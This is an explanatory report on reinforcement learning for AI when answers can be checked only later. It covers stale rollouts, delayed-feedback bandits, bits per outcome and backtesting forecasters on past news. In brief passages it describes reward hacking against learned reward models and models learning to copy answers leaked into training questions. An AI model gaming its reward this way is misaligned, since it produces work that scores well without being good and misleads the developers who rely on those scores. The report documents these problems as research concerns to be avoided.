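# Training AI where answers are checked only by later events, experiments or real-world results

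## Answers that can be checked only later

Developers train many AI systems by letting them attempt a task, marking the attempt, and adjusting them towards whatever earned a good mark. The time that marking takes varies widely by field. Tests can mark a computer program in seconds, but marking a forecast about an event next month means waiting until then, and marking a new drug means waiting for a trial that lasts years. In much of forecasting, laboratory science, medicine and business, nobody can tell whether the model's answer is good at the time it is given.

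In this report, a *verifier* is anything that grades an answer, whether a program, a person, an instrument or an event. The *outcome* is what happened in the world or in the experiment. The *resolution* is the moment the outcome becomes known, and the *resolution delay* is the time between the answer and the resolution.

### Learning from answers that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. For example, a model may be given a maths problem whose answer is a number. The model, which RL researchers call the *policy* because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs, writes a complete attempt with all its reasoning, called a *rollout*. A short program compares the final number with an answer key and gives a reward only if they match. The training software then updates the model, adjusting its internal weights slightly so that rollouts with higher reward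 become more likely, and the process repeats with new problems.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on openly released language models, gave this method its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its formula is short. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the checker returns

v(x, y) = α if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise,

and training maximises the average of v(x, y) − β · KL. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The formula ignores the reasoning on the way to the answer, so nobody has to read it. The Tulu team used about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions that a program could check for compliance. The gains were modest. Their smaller model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school word problems, and the larger one, already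 at 93.5%, did not move.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the method much further in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million marked attempts in total. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), described RLVR as the de facto new major stage of training in 2025.

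Mathematics and code came first because their answers were unusually easy to check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual verifiers: symbolic maths software, proof checkers, unit tests, database lookups and the results of games. A typical check is quick, uses few resources and gives the same result every time, and the model can retry the same problem from the same starting point. A program can still pass weak tests without being correct, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that correct answers to hard problems may be so rare that the policy seldom earns any reward to learn from.

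A second model can mark these answers without the wait, but learned reward models have weaknesses that give developers a reason to want the real outcome, even a late one. DeepSeek used such models for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage, because longer training against them risked *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. The Tulu team found that adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made results noisier. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes the loop in systems with no outside check as "only as strong as an LLM judging an LLM" (an LLM is a large language model).

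### Four difficulties behind "slow feedback"

*New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk abstract from the company Scale AI, contrasts rapid gains in maths and code with limited progress under "weak or delayed verification", in areas such as research planning and strategic decision-making. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as "slow, costly, and partially informative". Descriptions like these combine problems that have different causes, and solving one may not help with the others.

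Resolution delay is the most obvious of them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains language models to predict the next day's events. At 20:00 a model gives probabilities for 500 events, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. At 20:30 the following evening the system looks up what happened and computes the rewards. Because it waits for all 500 outcomes at once, a long delay need not mean a low *throughput*, the number of outcomes per day. The delay also depends on when sources publish the results. Over five days the system could not retrieve 35.65% of the outcomes on schedule, partly because sources published late and partly because organisers postponed or cancelled events. Delay can also be a problem when a program checks the answers. DeepSeek held back from large-scale RL on software engineering because the evaluations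 took too long to run.

Outcomes also differ in how much they cost to obtain. Dallas has weather whether or not anyone trains a model on it, so the outcome only has to be looked up, whereas an experiment happens only if somebody pays for it. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), which concerns short DNA strands that bind to chosen targets, notes that robotic laboratories have eased this constraint in chemistry and materials science, but that making and testing biological molecules remains slow and expensive.

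Outcomes are also noisy, so a good answer can be followed by a bad result. If an event really has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% will look wrong one time in five. Better record-keeping can't remove this noise, and only averaging over many questions reduces it. Measurement adds more noise, which better technique can reduce. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design recipes for making a protein in a broth of cell contents, without living cells, and had a robotic laboratory test them. In early plates, copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. After staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, the median variation fell to 17%.

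The last difficulty is the missing *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened under an action that nobody took. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem. The temperature in Dallas does not depend on the forecast, so the same outcome can be used to score every possible forecast. But a doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns how that patient would have done on drug B, even by waiting longer or measuring more precisely. A trial gets around the problem for the average patient by assigning people to treatments at random and comparing the groups.

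The table compares five kinds of question on all four difficulties. The forecast figures come from Han and colleagues, and the assay figures come from Smith and colleagues, whose cell-free reactions are similar to tests on living cells. For drugs, IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median length of the whole of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Entries without a number are rough judgements.

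| | Resolution delay | Cost per outcome | Noise | Missing counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day forecast | About a day, longer if the source publishes late | Almost nothing | High on any single question | Hardly a problem: one event marks every possible forecast |
| Cell assay | About 20 hours of incubation in the cell-free case, plus set-up; living cells often need days | Moderate: reagents and machine time | Moderate: 17% median variation between copies, after fixes | Small: rival recipes and controls share a plate |
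| Materials synthesis | Hours to days | Moderate, and lower with robots | Moderate: an impure ingredient can spoil a good recipe | Small: the laboratory can make the rival recipe next |
| Clinical trial | Often years; a median of 10 for the whole path to approval | Very high | High for one patient, much lower for the average of a large group | Complete for one patient; random assignment fills the gap for the average |
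| Company's change of strategy | Months to years | Very high, since the firm stakes its own business | Very high: rivals and the economy move at the same time | Close to complete: one firm, one history, usually no control group |

The forecast and the assay both take about a day, but they are hard to train on for different reasons. The forecaster gets outcomes almost free, but chance affects them a lot, while the laboratory has to pay for every outcome but can repeat the assay. The bottom two rows of the table differ even more. A large trial, once it ends, gives a fairly trustworthy comparison between two treatments. If a company changes strategy and is prospering three years later, it may have chosen well or just been lucky.

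### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement of the link between checking and training comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei starts from the observation that solving and checking can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku is slow to solve and trivial to check. A new diet is the reverse: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits the general population would take years. (The diet also has the other three difficulties. A study would need many paid-for participants, their health would vary for other reasons, and nobody could eat both diets at once.)

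Wei's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in Wei's sense, and delay affects them unequally:

1. *Objective truth*: everyone agrees what a good solution is. Delay leaves this alone. An election has an agreed winner however long the wait.
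2. *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds. Delay breaks this outright.
3. *Scalable to verify*: a verifier can check many solutions at the same time. Delay need not matter here, as the 500 parallel forecasts show. Cost does.
4. *Low noise*: the check tracks the quality of the solution closely. Delay can do indirect damage, because a longer wait gives other causes more time to act on the outcome.
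5. *Continuous reward*: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are. Delay leaves this alone too. A trial that runs for years can still return a graded measure.

Wei's list does not include the missing counterfactual, perhaps because Wei's main examples are problems that a solver can attempt as often as it likes. Karpathy's shorter list, which Willison also quotes, comes closer. An environment must be "resettable", so that a new attempt can start afresh, as well as efficient and rewardable. A company that has tried one strategy cannot reset its market and try the other.

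Wei offers no unit of verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. The main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks that could have counted against the law. The threshold of a few seconds is too strict as a requirement. The delay in FutureWorld is about 88,000 seconds, and the three small models that Han and colleagues trained there still generally improved over eight days. The law is more believable as a claim that slow tasks are harder, but still possible, to train on.

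### A property of the domain, or of what people have built for it?

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. Competition maths is trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and code is quick to mark once there are good tests. DeepSeek had to create its own tests for 7,655 problems it collected from two programming-contest sites, because the sites do not publish their test cases. It had an earlier model write programs to generate tests, used known correct submissions to throw out the faulty ones, and kept those that caught known wrong submissions.

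According to Dubach's account in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks that a model's skill depends on what laboratories choose to put into RL, that everything can eventually be automated, and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which this happens. On this view, a domain is often slow because nobody has yet built the equivalent of a test suite for it.

Physical experiments give that view some support. OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove it. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but its own experiment is consistent with the claim. Smith and colleagues completed six rounds in six months. GPT-5 planned the first round without any experimental data and each later one using earlier results. The reaction itself takes about 20 hours, while a round took about a month, roughly 36 times as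 long, so very little of the delay came from the biology. Some of the time went to testing a large number of recipes, 29,527 in all, and some to improving ingredients and equipment.

The time it takes to develop a drug also changes for reasons other than human biology. It was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA (2026) reports that enrolling patients took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software that matches patients to trials could shorten recruitment, but that formal and theoretical fields may speed up first.

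Some waits cannot be shortened by better organisation. A trial that measures survival at five years needs at least five years after its last patient joins, and money cannot bring next month's election forward. Existing systems do not show how common such waits are. *Autonomous Research Agents* counts only nine AI systems that close the whole loop from hypothesis to tested result. Seven rely on a check that a computer can run, and only one, a materials-science system from 2020 called CAMEO, has outside confirmation from physical experiments. That could be because physical experiments are unavoidably slow, or merely because builders started where checking was easy. Telling which requires separating the time each process itself takes, such as for a tumour to return or customers to change their habits, from the time lost to queues, missing equipment and unkept records. It is disputed whether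 the time the process takes limits how fast a model can be trained, because the model may be able to learn from something other than the delayed outcome.

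## What a delay costs a learner

A learner can receive many outcomes even when each one takes a long time to arrive. Suppose a developer issues 500 yes/no questions every day for a year, the same daily number as FutureWorld, and trains a model on the results as they come in. If each question takes one day to resolve, all but the last day's questions resolve within the year, giving 182,000 outcomes. If each takes 30 days, the questions from the first 335 days resolve in time, giving 167,500. Making the delay 30 times as long reduces the data by only 8%. With a 365-day delay, nothing resolves in the first year, but from then on 500 outcomes arrive every day, as with the shorter delays.

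The delay reduces the number of *sequential rounds*, meaning cycles in which the learner uses the last cycle's outcomes to choose new questions or experiments. If each round has to wait for the one before, a year allows 365 rounds with a one-day delay, about 12 with a one-month delay, and 1 with a one-year delay.

| Resolution delay | Outcomes in year 1 | Outcomes in year 2 | Questions awaiting an outcome, once the flow is steady | Sequential rounds per year |
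|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 182,000 | 182,500 | 500 | 365 |
| 30 days | 167,500 | 182,500 | 15,000 | About 12 |
| 365 days | 0 | 182,500 | 182,500 | 1 |

So a delay costs a fixed wait at the start and most of the adaptivity, but not most of the data.

Collecting 167,500 outcomes in a year depends on *pipelining*, which means issuing new questions before the old ones have resolved. A developer who asks 500 questions, waits 30 days, and only then asks 500 more will collect about 6,000. With pipelining, the model can learn every day after the first month, but always from questions issued a month earlier. If each step depends on the result of the last, only about 12 steps fit in a year.

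How much a delay matters depends on the task. A forecaster's questions are about upcoming events and would be much the same whatever the earlier results were. A chemist looking for a better recipe loses more, because each result helps them choose which recipes to test next. The GPT-5 protein experiment had only six rounds in which to adjust what was tested.

### Training on answers from an older model

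Pipelining has the side effect of training the model on its old answers. If the developer updates the model once a day, the outcome of a 30-day question arrives 30 updates after the model answered it. By then, the model may have changed so much that it would no longer answer that way. RL researchers call such an answer a *stale rollout*. Stale rollouts cause trouble for methods like Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout by comparing its reward with the average for several rollouts on the same question.

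The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which weights each old rollout by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it. For a question x and a response y, the weight is

ρ = π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x),

where π_then is the policy that wrote the response and π_now is the policy in training. The current policy's average reward equals the average of ρ × reward over the old policy's responses. If the old model answered "80%" in a fifth of its attempts and the current one does so in a tenth, each old "80%" counts half.

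*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected update is right on average, however long the delay. But the weights used in the correction become very uneven. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), so small changes compound. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and that one response outweighs the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap or discard large weights. This makes training more stable but biases it, because the responses with large weights are the ones the current model has become more likely to produce.

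Most research on stale rollouts is meant to keep expensive chips busy, not to cope with slow outcomes. In *asynchronous* training, some machines keep writing rollouts while others update the model. *COPC* (2026) reports that this makes training steps 1.7 times as fast as when the two groups take turns. Delay is measured in model updates in the equations, not in hours, so the results are also relevant to slow outcomes.

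He and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems, holding back its rollouts for a fixed number of updates. With no delay, the three methods they compared scored about the same. With a delay of 128 updates, plain GRPO scored 35.33% on test problems, and a variant that discards any rollout whose weight exceeds a cap scored 55.41%. The team's own method scored 59.03%. It averages the weights of all the rollouts on a question and scales the whole group down by one factor if the average exceeds the cap. At one update a day, 128 updates would take more than four months. The grading in this experiment was exact, though, and noisy outcomes might make stale data harder to use.

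He and colleagues also worked out how much delay their method tolerates. If the delay stays constant throughout a run of N updates, it can be proportional to N^(3/8) without worsening the guaranteed rate of convergence, so a run ten times as long can tolerate a delay about 2.4 times as long. With longer delays the guaranteed rate is worse, but convergence is still guaranteed as long as the delay grows more slowly than N.

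Without a correction for staleness, the developer has to train with smaller updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested plain GRPO, refreshing the model that writes the rollouts only once every S updates. The largest safe learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell roughly as 1/S. Above that rate, the reward could improve for a while and then collapse abruptly. Lowering the rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a run could still fail after a long stretch of improvement.

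*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to tokens that appear in low-scoring responses and that the current model has already become unlikely to write. Relaxing GRPO's usual limits on the weights restored strong early learning, which suggests that the old rollouts still held useful information.

Discarding the oldest rollouts is simpler but distorts the training data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up while a model writes a response from the lag while the finished response waits. It warns that discarding by age may reject responses to harder problems, because they take longer to write. When outcomes are slow, nearly all the lag comes from waiting, so a developer who discarded late outcomes would train a forecaster mostly on short-range questions.

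Developers can avoid this problem in forecasting because one outcome can be used to score every possible forecast. They can store each question with the evidence available at the time, then have the current model answer it once the outcome is known. The rollout is then fresh, provided that no information about the outcome has leaked into the model or the evidence. This is harder in laboratory work because an assay result applies to the molecule that was made, and the current model might propose a different one.

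### When delay adds to the losses and when it multiplies them

The theory of *bandits* gives a more general account of what delay costs. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among several actions whose rewards the learner doesn't know in advance and sees only for the action it takes. Researchers measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost by not having taken the best single action all along. After n choices,

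R(n) = max over a of Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t),

where a_t is the action the learner took at time t, r_t(a) is the reward that action a would have earned then, and both sums run from t = 1 to n.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on whether the odds stay fixed. If every action pays off with unchanging odds (the *stochastic* case), delay only adds to the regret:

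expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δ_i G_i.

Here Δ_i is how much worse action i is than the best action, on average, and G_i is the expected peak number of outstanding outcomes for that action. Suppose a clinic treats one patient a day with one of two drugs, which work 60% and 50% of the time, and each result takes 30 days. At most 30 results are outstanding, so the delay causes at most 0.1 × 30 = 3 extra treatment failures, whether the clinic continues for one year or ten. If it treats ten patients a day, the limit rises to 30 extra failures among ten times as many patients. The number of extra failures stays bounded because the drugs' success rates don't change, so a month-old result is as informative as a new one.

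In the *adversarial* case, the rewards can change in any way, including the worst way for the learner. Joulani and colleagues handled this by running several copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes a choice, then waits for its outcome before making another. With 30 outcomes outstanding, the method uses 31 copies, and each learns from about one choice in 31. If the algorithm's regret without delay grows as √n, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes √31, or about 5.6, times as large.

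The 2013 paper had matching lower bounds only for the case where the learner also sees what the other actions would have earned, so it left open whether a better algorithm could reduce the penalty. Later work did reduce it. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give the best possible adversarial regret as being of the order of

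√(KT) + √D,

where K is the number of actions, T the number of choices and D the sum of all the delays. With ten actions and a constant delay of 30 choices, regret is about 2.7 times what it would be without delay, ignoring constant factors. So delay adds a separate term here as well, but that term keeps growing for as long as the run lasts. In the stochastic case it does not grow, and their algorithm cuts the 2013 penalty by a factor of about K. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (2023) makes the same separation between the cost of delay and the cost of seeing only one's own reward, and extends it to problems in which an action changes the situation the learner faces next.

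These theorems cover choices from a short list or a similarly simple set, so they can't be used to calculate how much delay hurts a language model that can write anything. They do suggest that delay hurts most when conditions change before the result arrives. A chemical reaction will behave next month much as it does now, which is close to the stochastic case. But a company's prices have a different effect once its rivals have reacted, so a delayed result may no longer reflect the current market.

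### One bit per outcome

However long a rollout is, and however long its outcome takes to arrive, a yes/no result carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, the most it can learn from one result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which comes to 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who works through the formula in *bits per sample*, concludes that RL needs tasks at which the model already succeeds fairly often.

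The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Early in pretraining, a model can gain at most about 16 bits from each token, which is enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Later it can guess much of the text, and Ord puts the gain at about 3 bits per token. For RL, Ord assumed one pass/fail mark per rollout, which carries at most 1 bit. The reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, so they gained less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guessed that longer software tasks would take a million tokens, which would give less than 1 bit per million. Overall, Ord estimated that moving from pretraining to RL had cut the information available per hour of training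 by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Ord presents these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less. Giving partial credit would raise the limit for RL, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of that information. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Ord guesses that because RL provides so little information, it produces large gains on the trained tasks and little improvement elsewhere.

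A direct reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be next to impossible in pretraining. It explains this by arguing that RL's few bits are all about success at the task, while most of pretraining's bits concern incidental wording. It accepts that RL supplies few bits, and infers that RL works only on a model already close to being able to do the task.

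Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, provide evidence that a few bits can be enough. They applied RL to a model with about 7.6 billion parameters but let it change only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score on school word problems rose from 76% to 91%, though another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2%, so the true gain may be much smaller. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. The result fits the reply's account, since 26 bytes can't have taught the model arithmetic and must have drawn out an ability that was mostly there.

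In slow domains, the useful measure is the total number of bits that outcomes can supply. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes an RL run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. Making 500 yes/no forecasts a day for a year, with a one-day delay, supplies at most 182,000 bits (about 23 kilobytes). More attempts per question don't raise that limit, because all forecasts of an event are checked against the same one-bit outcome. Based on the evidence from maths, that many bits could be plenty to improve a model that already forecasts passably. A domain with a few dozen outcomes a year supplies far less information, even if each outcome arrives the next morning.

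### Which step earned the reward

A single mark at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which steps helped. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. In basic GRPO, every token in a response gets the same credit. If a forecaster runs 20 searches, misreads one and still ends up with a good probability, training makes all 20 steps more likely, including the misreading. *STRIDE* (2026) states formally that responses with quite different errors get the same zero, and that this one bit cannot show where or why each went wrong.

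The method still works because it averages over many attempts. Steps that help appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, while irrelevant steps appear equally often in both, so their effects cancel. Morris and colleagues explain RL's efficiency this way. But averaging requires many attempts at similar tasks, which are often unavailable in domains where results arrive slowly.

Credit assignment gets harder with the number of steps, not the length of the wait. A one-line forecast of an election four years away poses almost no credit-assignment problem despite the delay. A coding agent that takes 5,000 actions in an afternoon gets its result quickly, but it is hard to tell which actions contributed to it. A company's strategy has both a long delay and a hard credit-assignment problem, because it involves thousands of decisions and the result arrives years later.

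Nathan Lambert's *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025) named credit assignment and stale rollouts as the two bottlenecks for RL on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. Lambert expected rollouts to grow from at most 100,000 tokens to between 1 million and 100 million. In maths, a hopeful precedent, many researchers had thought models would need marks for each step, but scaling up training on the final mark worked better. Lambert still leaned slightly towards pessimism, because hard problems usually take many tries and OpenAI's description of Deep Research suggested that the company had trained the model on component skills, not on the end result of a long investigation.

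One remedy is to estimate the final reward partway through an attempt. A *value function* predicts how an unfinished attempt will turn out, and a process reward model scores each step. Patel notes that DeepSeek had trouble making such signals useful for language models. *COPC* shows that delay also makes these estimates outdated, because they depend on what the old policy would have done next. The researchers therefore had to correct the estimates and the weights of old rollouts together.

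### Waiting to find out whether training worked

Evaluation has to wait for outcomes as well. Forecasters commonly use the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a new model beats the old one by 0.01 on average, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a 95% confidence interval around a measured gap of 0.01 to exclude zero, the developer needs about

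n = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

resolved questions. Even then chance will hide a true gap of 0.01 about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes about 785 questions. Halving the gap quadruples either number. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and ten questions about tomorrow's temperature in Dallas are not.

A developer who writes 500 questions a day can produce 384 in less than a day, then has to wait for the outcomes, whether that takes a day or a year. A company that makes 20 comparable decisions a year would need about 19 years to collect 384 outcomes, even if each result arrived overnight.

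Developers also have to wait again each time they test a change to the training method. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse sweep of trial runs to find a safe learning rate, and choosing a reward or a question set takes trials too. If a developer tries ten changes in succession and tests each on new questions that take 30 days to resolve, the tests alone take 300 days. The developer could instead test all ten side by side and wait only once, but then couldn't use the result of one change to choose the next.

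## Training on events that have already happened

Developers can avoid much of this waiting by training on events that have already happened. A language model's training data contains nothing published after its *training cutoff*. If the cutoff was in January and it is now October, the data doesn't include the result of a parliamentary vote held in July, but the developer can look it up. The developer can give the model news from before the vote, ask it to forecast the result and mark the forecast immediately. Testing a forecaster on past events, while hiding everything published after the forecast date, is called *backtesting*, and the same procedure can supply rewards for training.

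Using past events also speeds up the search for better training methods, because a developer can test changes without waiting for new outcomes. But the developer has to find many suitable past events and prevent *leakage*, the forecasters' term for an outcome reaching the model before it answers.

### From news articles to training questions

Early projects mostly took their questions from prediction markets, websites where people bet on events. These sites have too few questions for large-scale training, and most are yes/no questions, on which a model that reasons badly is often rewarded by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead generated open-ended questions from news reports, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Their dataset, OpenForesight, was built from 248,321 English-language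 articles published from June 2023 to April 2025, about three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. The team took the articles from a public archive of monthly news-site snapshots, so the text excludes later edits.

| Step | What happens | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A language model writes three questions per article, each with background, a resolution rule, a date and a short answer | 744,963 |
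| Validation | A second model rejects questions that the article does not settle, that are not about the future or that have no single clear answer | 295,274 |
| Choice | The second model keeps the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leak removal | The second model rewrites text that gives the answer away, and a text search removes any questions that still contain it | 150,500 |
| Answer type | Filtering removes unsuitable answers, mainly numbers | 62,279 |
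| Date | Only questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 stay | 52,183 |

At 500 questions a day, the rate in FutureWorld, collecting this many outcomes live would take 104 days plus the resolution delay.

More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer in their own text, although the instructions forbade it. If the background to a question names the new prime minister, for example, the model can earn the reward by copying the name, and training then teaches it to look for leaked answers. Removing these leaks meant changing many questions but deleting few.

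Chandak and colleagues measured the damage by training the same model on three versions of the data. The model became worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved when trained on 30,000 questions from which they had removed the leaks. It improved even more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, and needed a third as many training steps. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also attributes the harm from uncurated questions to shortcuts of this kind.

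The team created OpenForecaster-8B by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the full dataset and about 2,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each prompt included up to five short news excerpts, all published at least a month before the resolution date. The reward combined correctness with the quality of the stated probability.

The test set for OpenForecaster-8B had 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. The model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. It gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, but less often than some of the other large models. The gains from training varied by topic. On a smaller set of questions from the Guardian, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% on world news, which had only 20 questions, and stayed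 at 43% on 37 sports questions. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster-8B beat several larger models but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

Training also improved the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration also improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). Leaked news can't explain an improvement on science questions, so the model must have learned something general about how far to trust its own answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false statements, for example by having the model reply "I do not know" when its stated probability is below 10%.

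### Writing the question before looking at the outcome

OpenForesight's questions come from articles that report the answer, which is why so many of them revealed it. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to write yes/no questions from only the news articles available up to a chosen date. The model in training, called the *predictor*, sees only those articles. A separate language model that training does not change, called the *resolver*, then reads later news to determine what happened, without seeing the forecast. The team discards questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence.

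The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, sampling four forecasts for each. They then tested it on 500 later questions made by the same software and on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and lower is better in every column.

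| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

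Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the untrained model scored barely better than that. Much of the gain may have come from better calibration. A forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right three times in four also scores 0.25. Saying 25% or 75% instead would lower the score to about 0.19, without making the forecaster any better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The published scores don't show how much the trained model improved at telling them apart.

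Qwen3's training data may cover some of the test events, because the test forecasts begin in February 2025 and the model came out in April 2025 with no official training cutoff. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it recalled little about these events. OpenForecaster's test avoids the problem because all its events happened after the model's release.

### Letting the model search the past

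In both projects, software chose the news that the model would read, which may limit how well the model can forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 512 popular questions from the betting site Polymarket. Each question came with a few paragraphs of news summary, written in advance by another model. The models were trained to predict the market's current price rather than the outcome. All three sizes improved and then stopped at about the same level, somewhat better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same summaries. Since the bigger models did no better, Levy concluded that the summaries were limiting performance. When a summary got events wrong, the trained models repeated the mistake.

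Levy first tried training models on real outcomes and letting them read old versions of Wikipedia articles, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy said that a flaw in the reward calculation, which other researchers had since identified, weakened those results. The failure is therefore weak evidence against training on outcomes.

Levy next built an imitation of the internet as it stood on the forecast date, described in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*. The model can search old Wikipedia revisions and a dated news service. When it opens a web page, it gets a stored copy from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Financial data and search trends stop at the forecast date, and the model can also run code. Levy used this environment to train DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger open model,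 this time on real outcomes. Training with as few as three tool calls per forecast carried over to tests with ten, and using so few calls kept the cost to thousands of dollars.

In a backtest on 100 resolved Metaculus questions from spring 2026, the trained model beat leading closed models, and its score was still improving when training stopped. The test is too small to detect a gap in Brier score below about 0.02, assuming the same spread as in the earlier sample-size example. Levy also compared several versions of the model on the same 100 questions, which inflates the best version's score. And because Levy changed the tools and the training questions along the way, we can't tell from the test how much of the gain came from the time-masked web. In March 2026 one version won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus competitions, so at least some of the skill carried over to events whose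 outcomes nobody yet knew.

In a more controlled experiment, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, was trained to forecast by searching a dated news archive. It trained on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, all after its release. On 230 later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (The scores run from 0 to 2 because many questions have several possible answers and the team adds up the squared gaps for all of them.) OpenForecaster's training recipe, applied to the same model, raised accuracy only to 42.8% and worsened the Brier score to 0.765, although it did help on a second benchmark. Ye and colleagues think this is because the recipe trains the model on news chosen for it. After this training, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast,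 down from 12.4.

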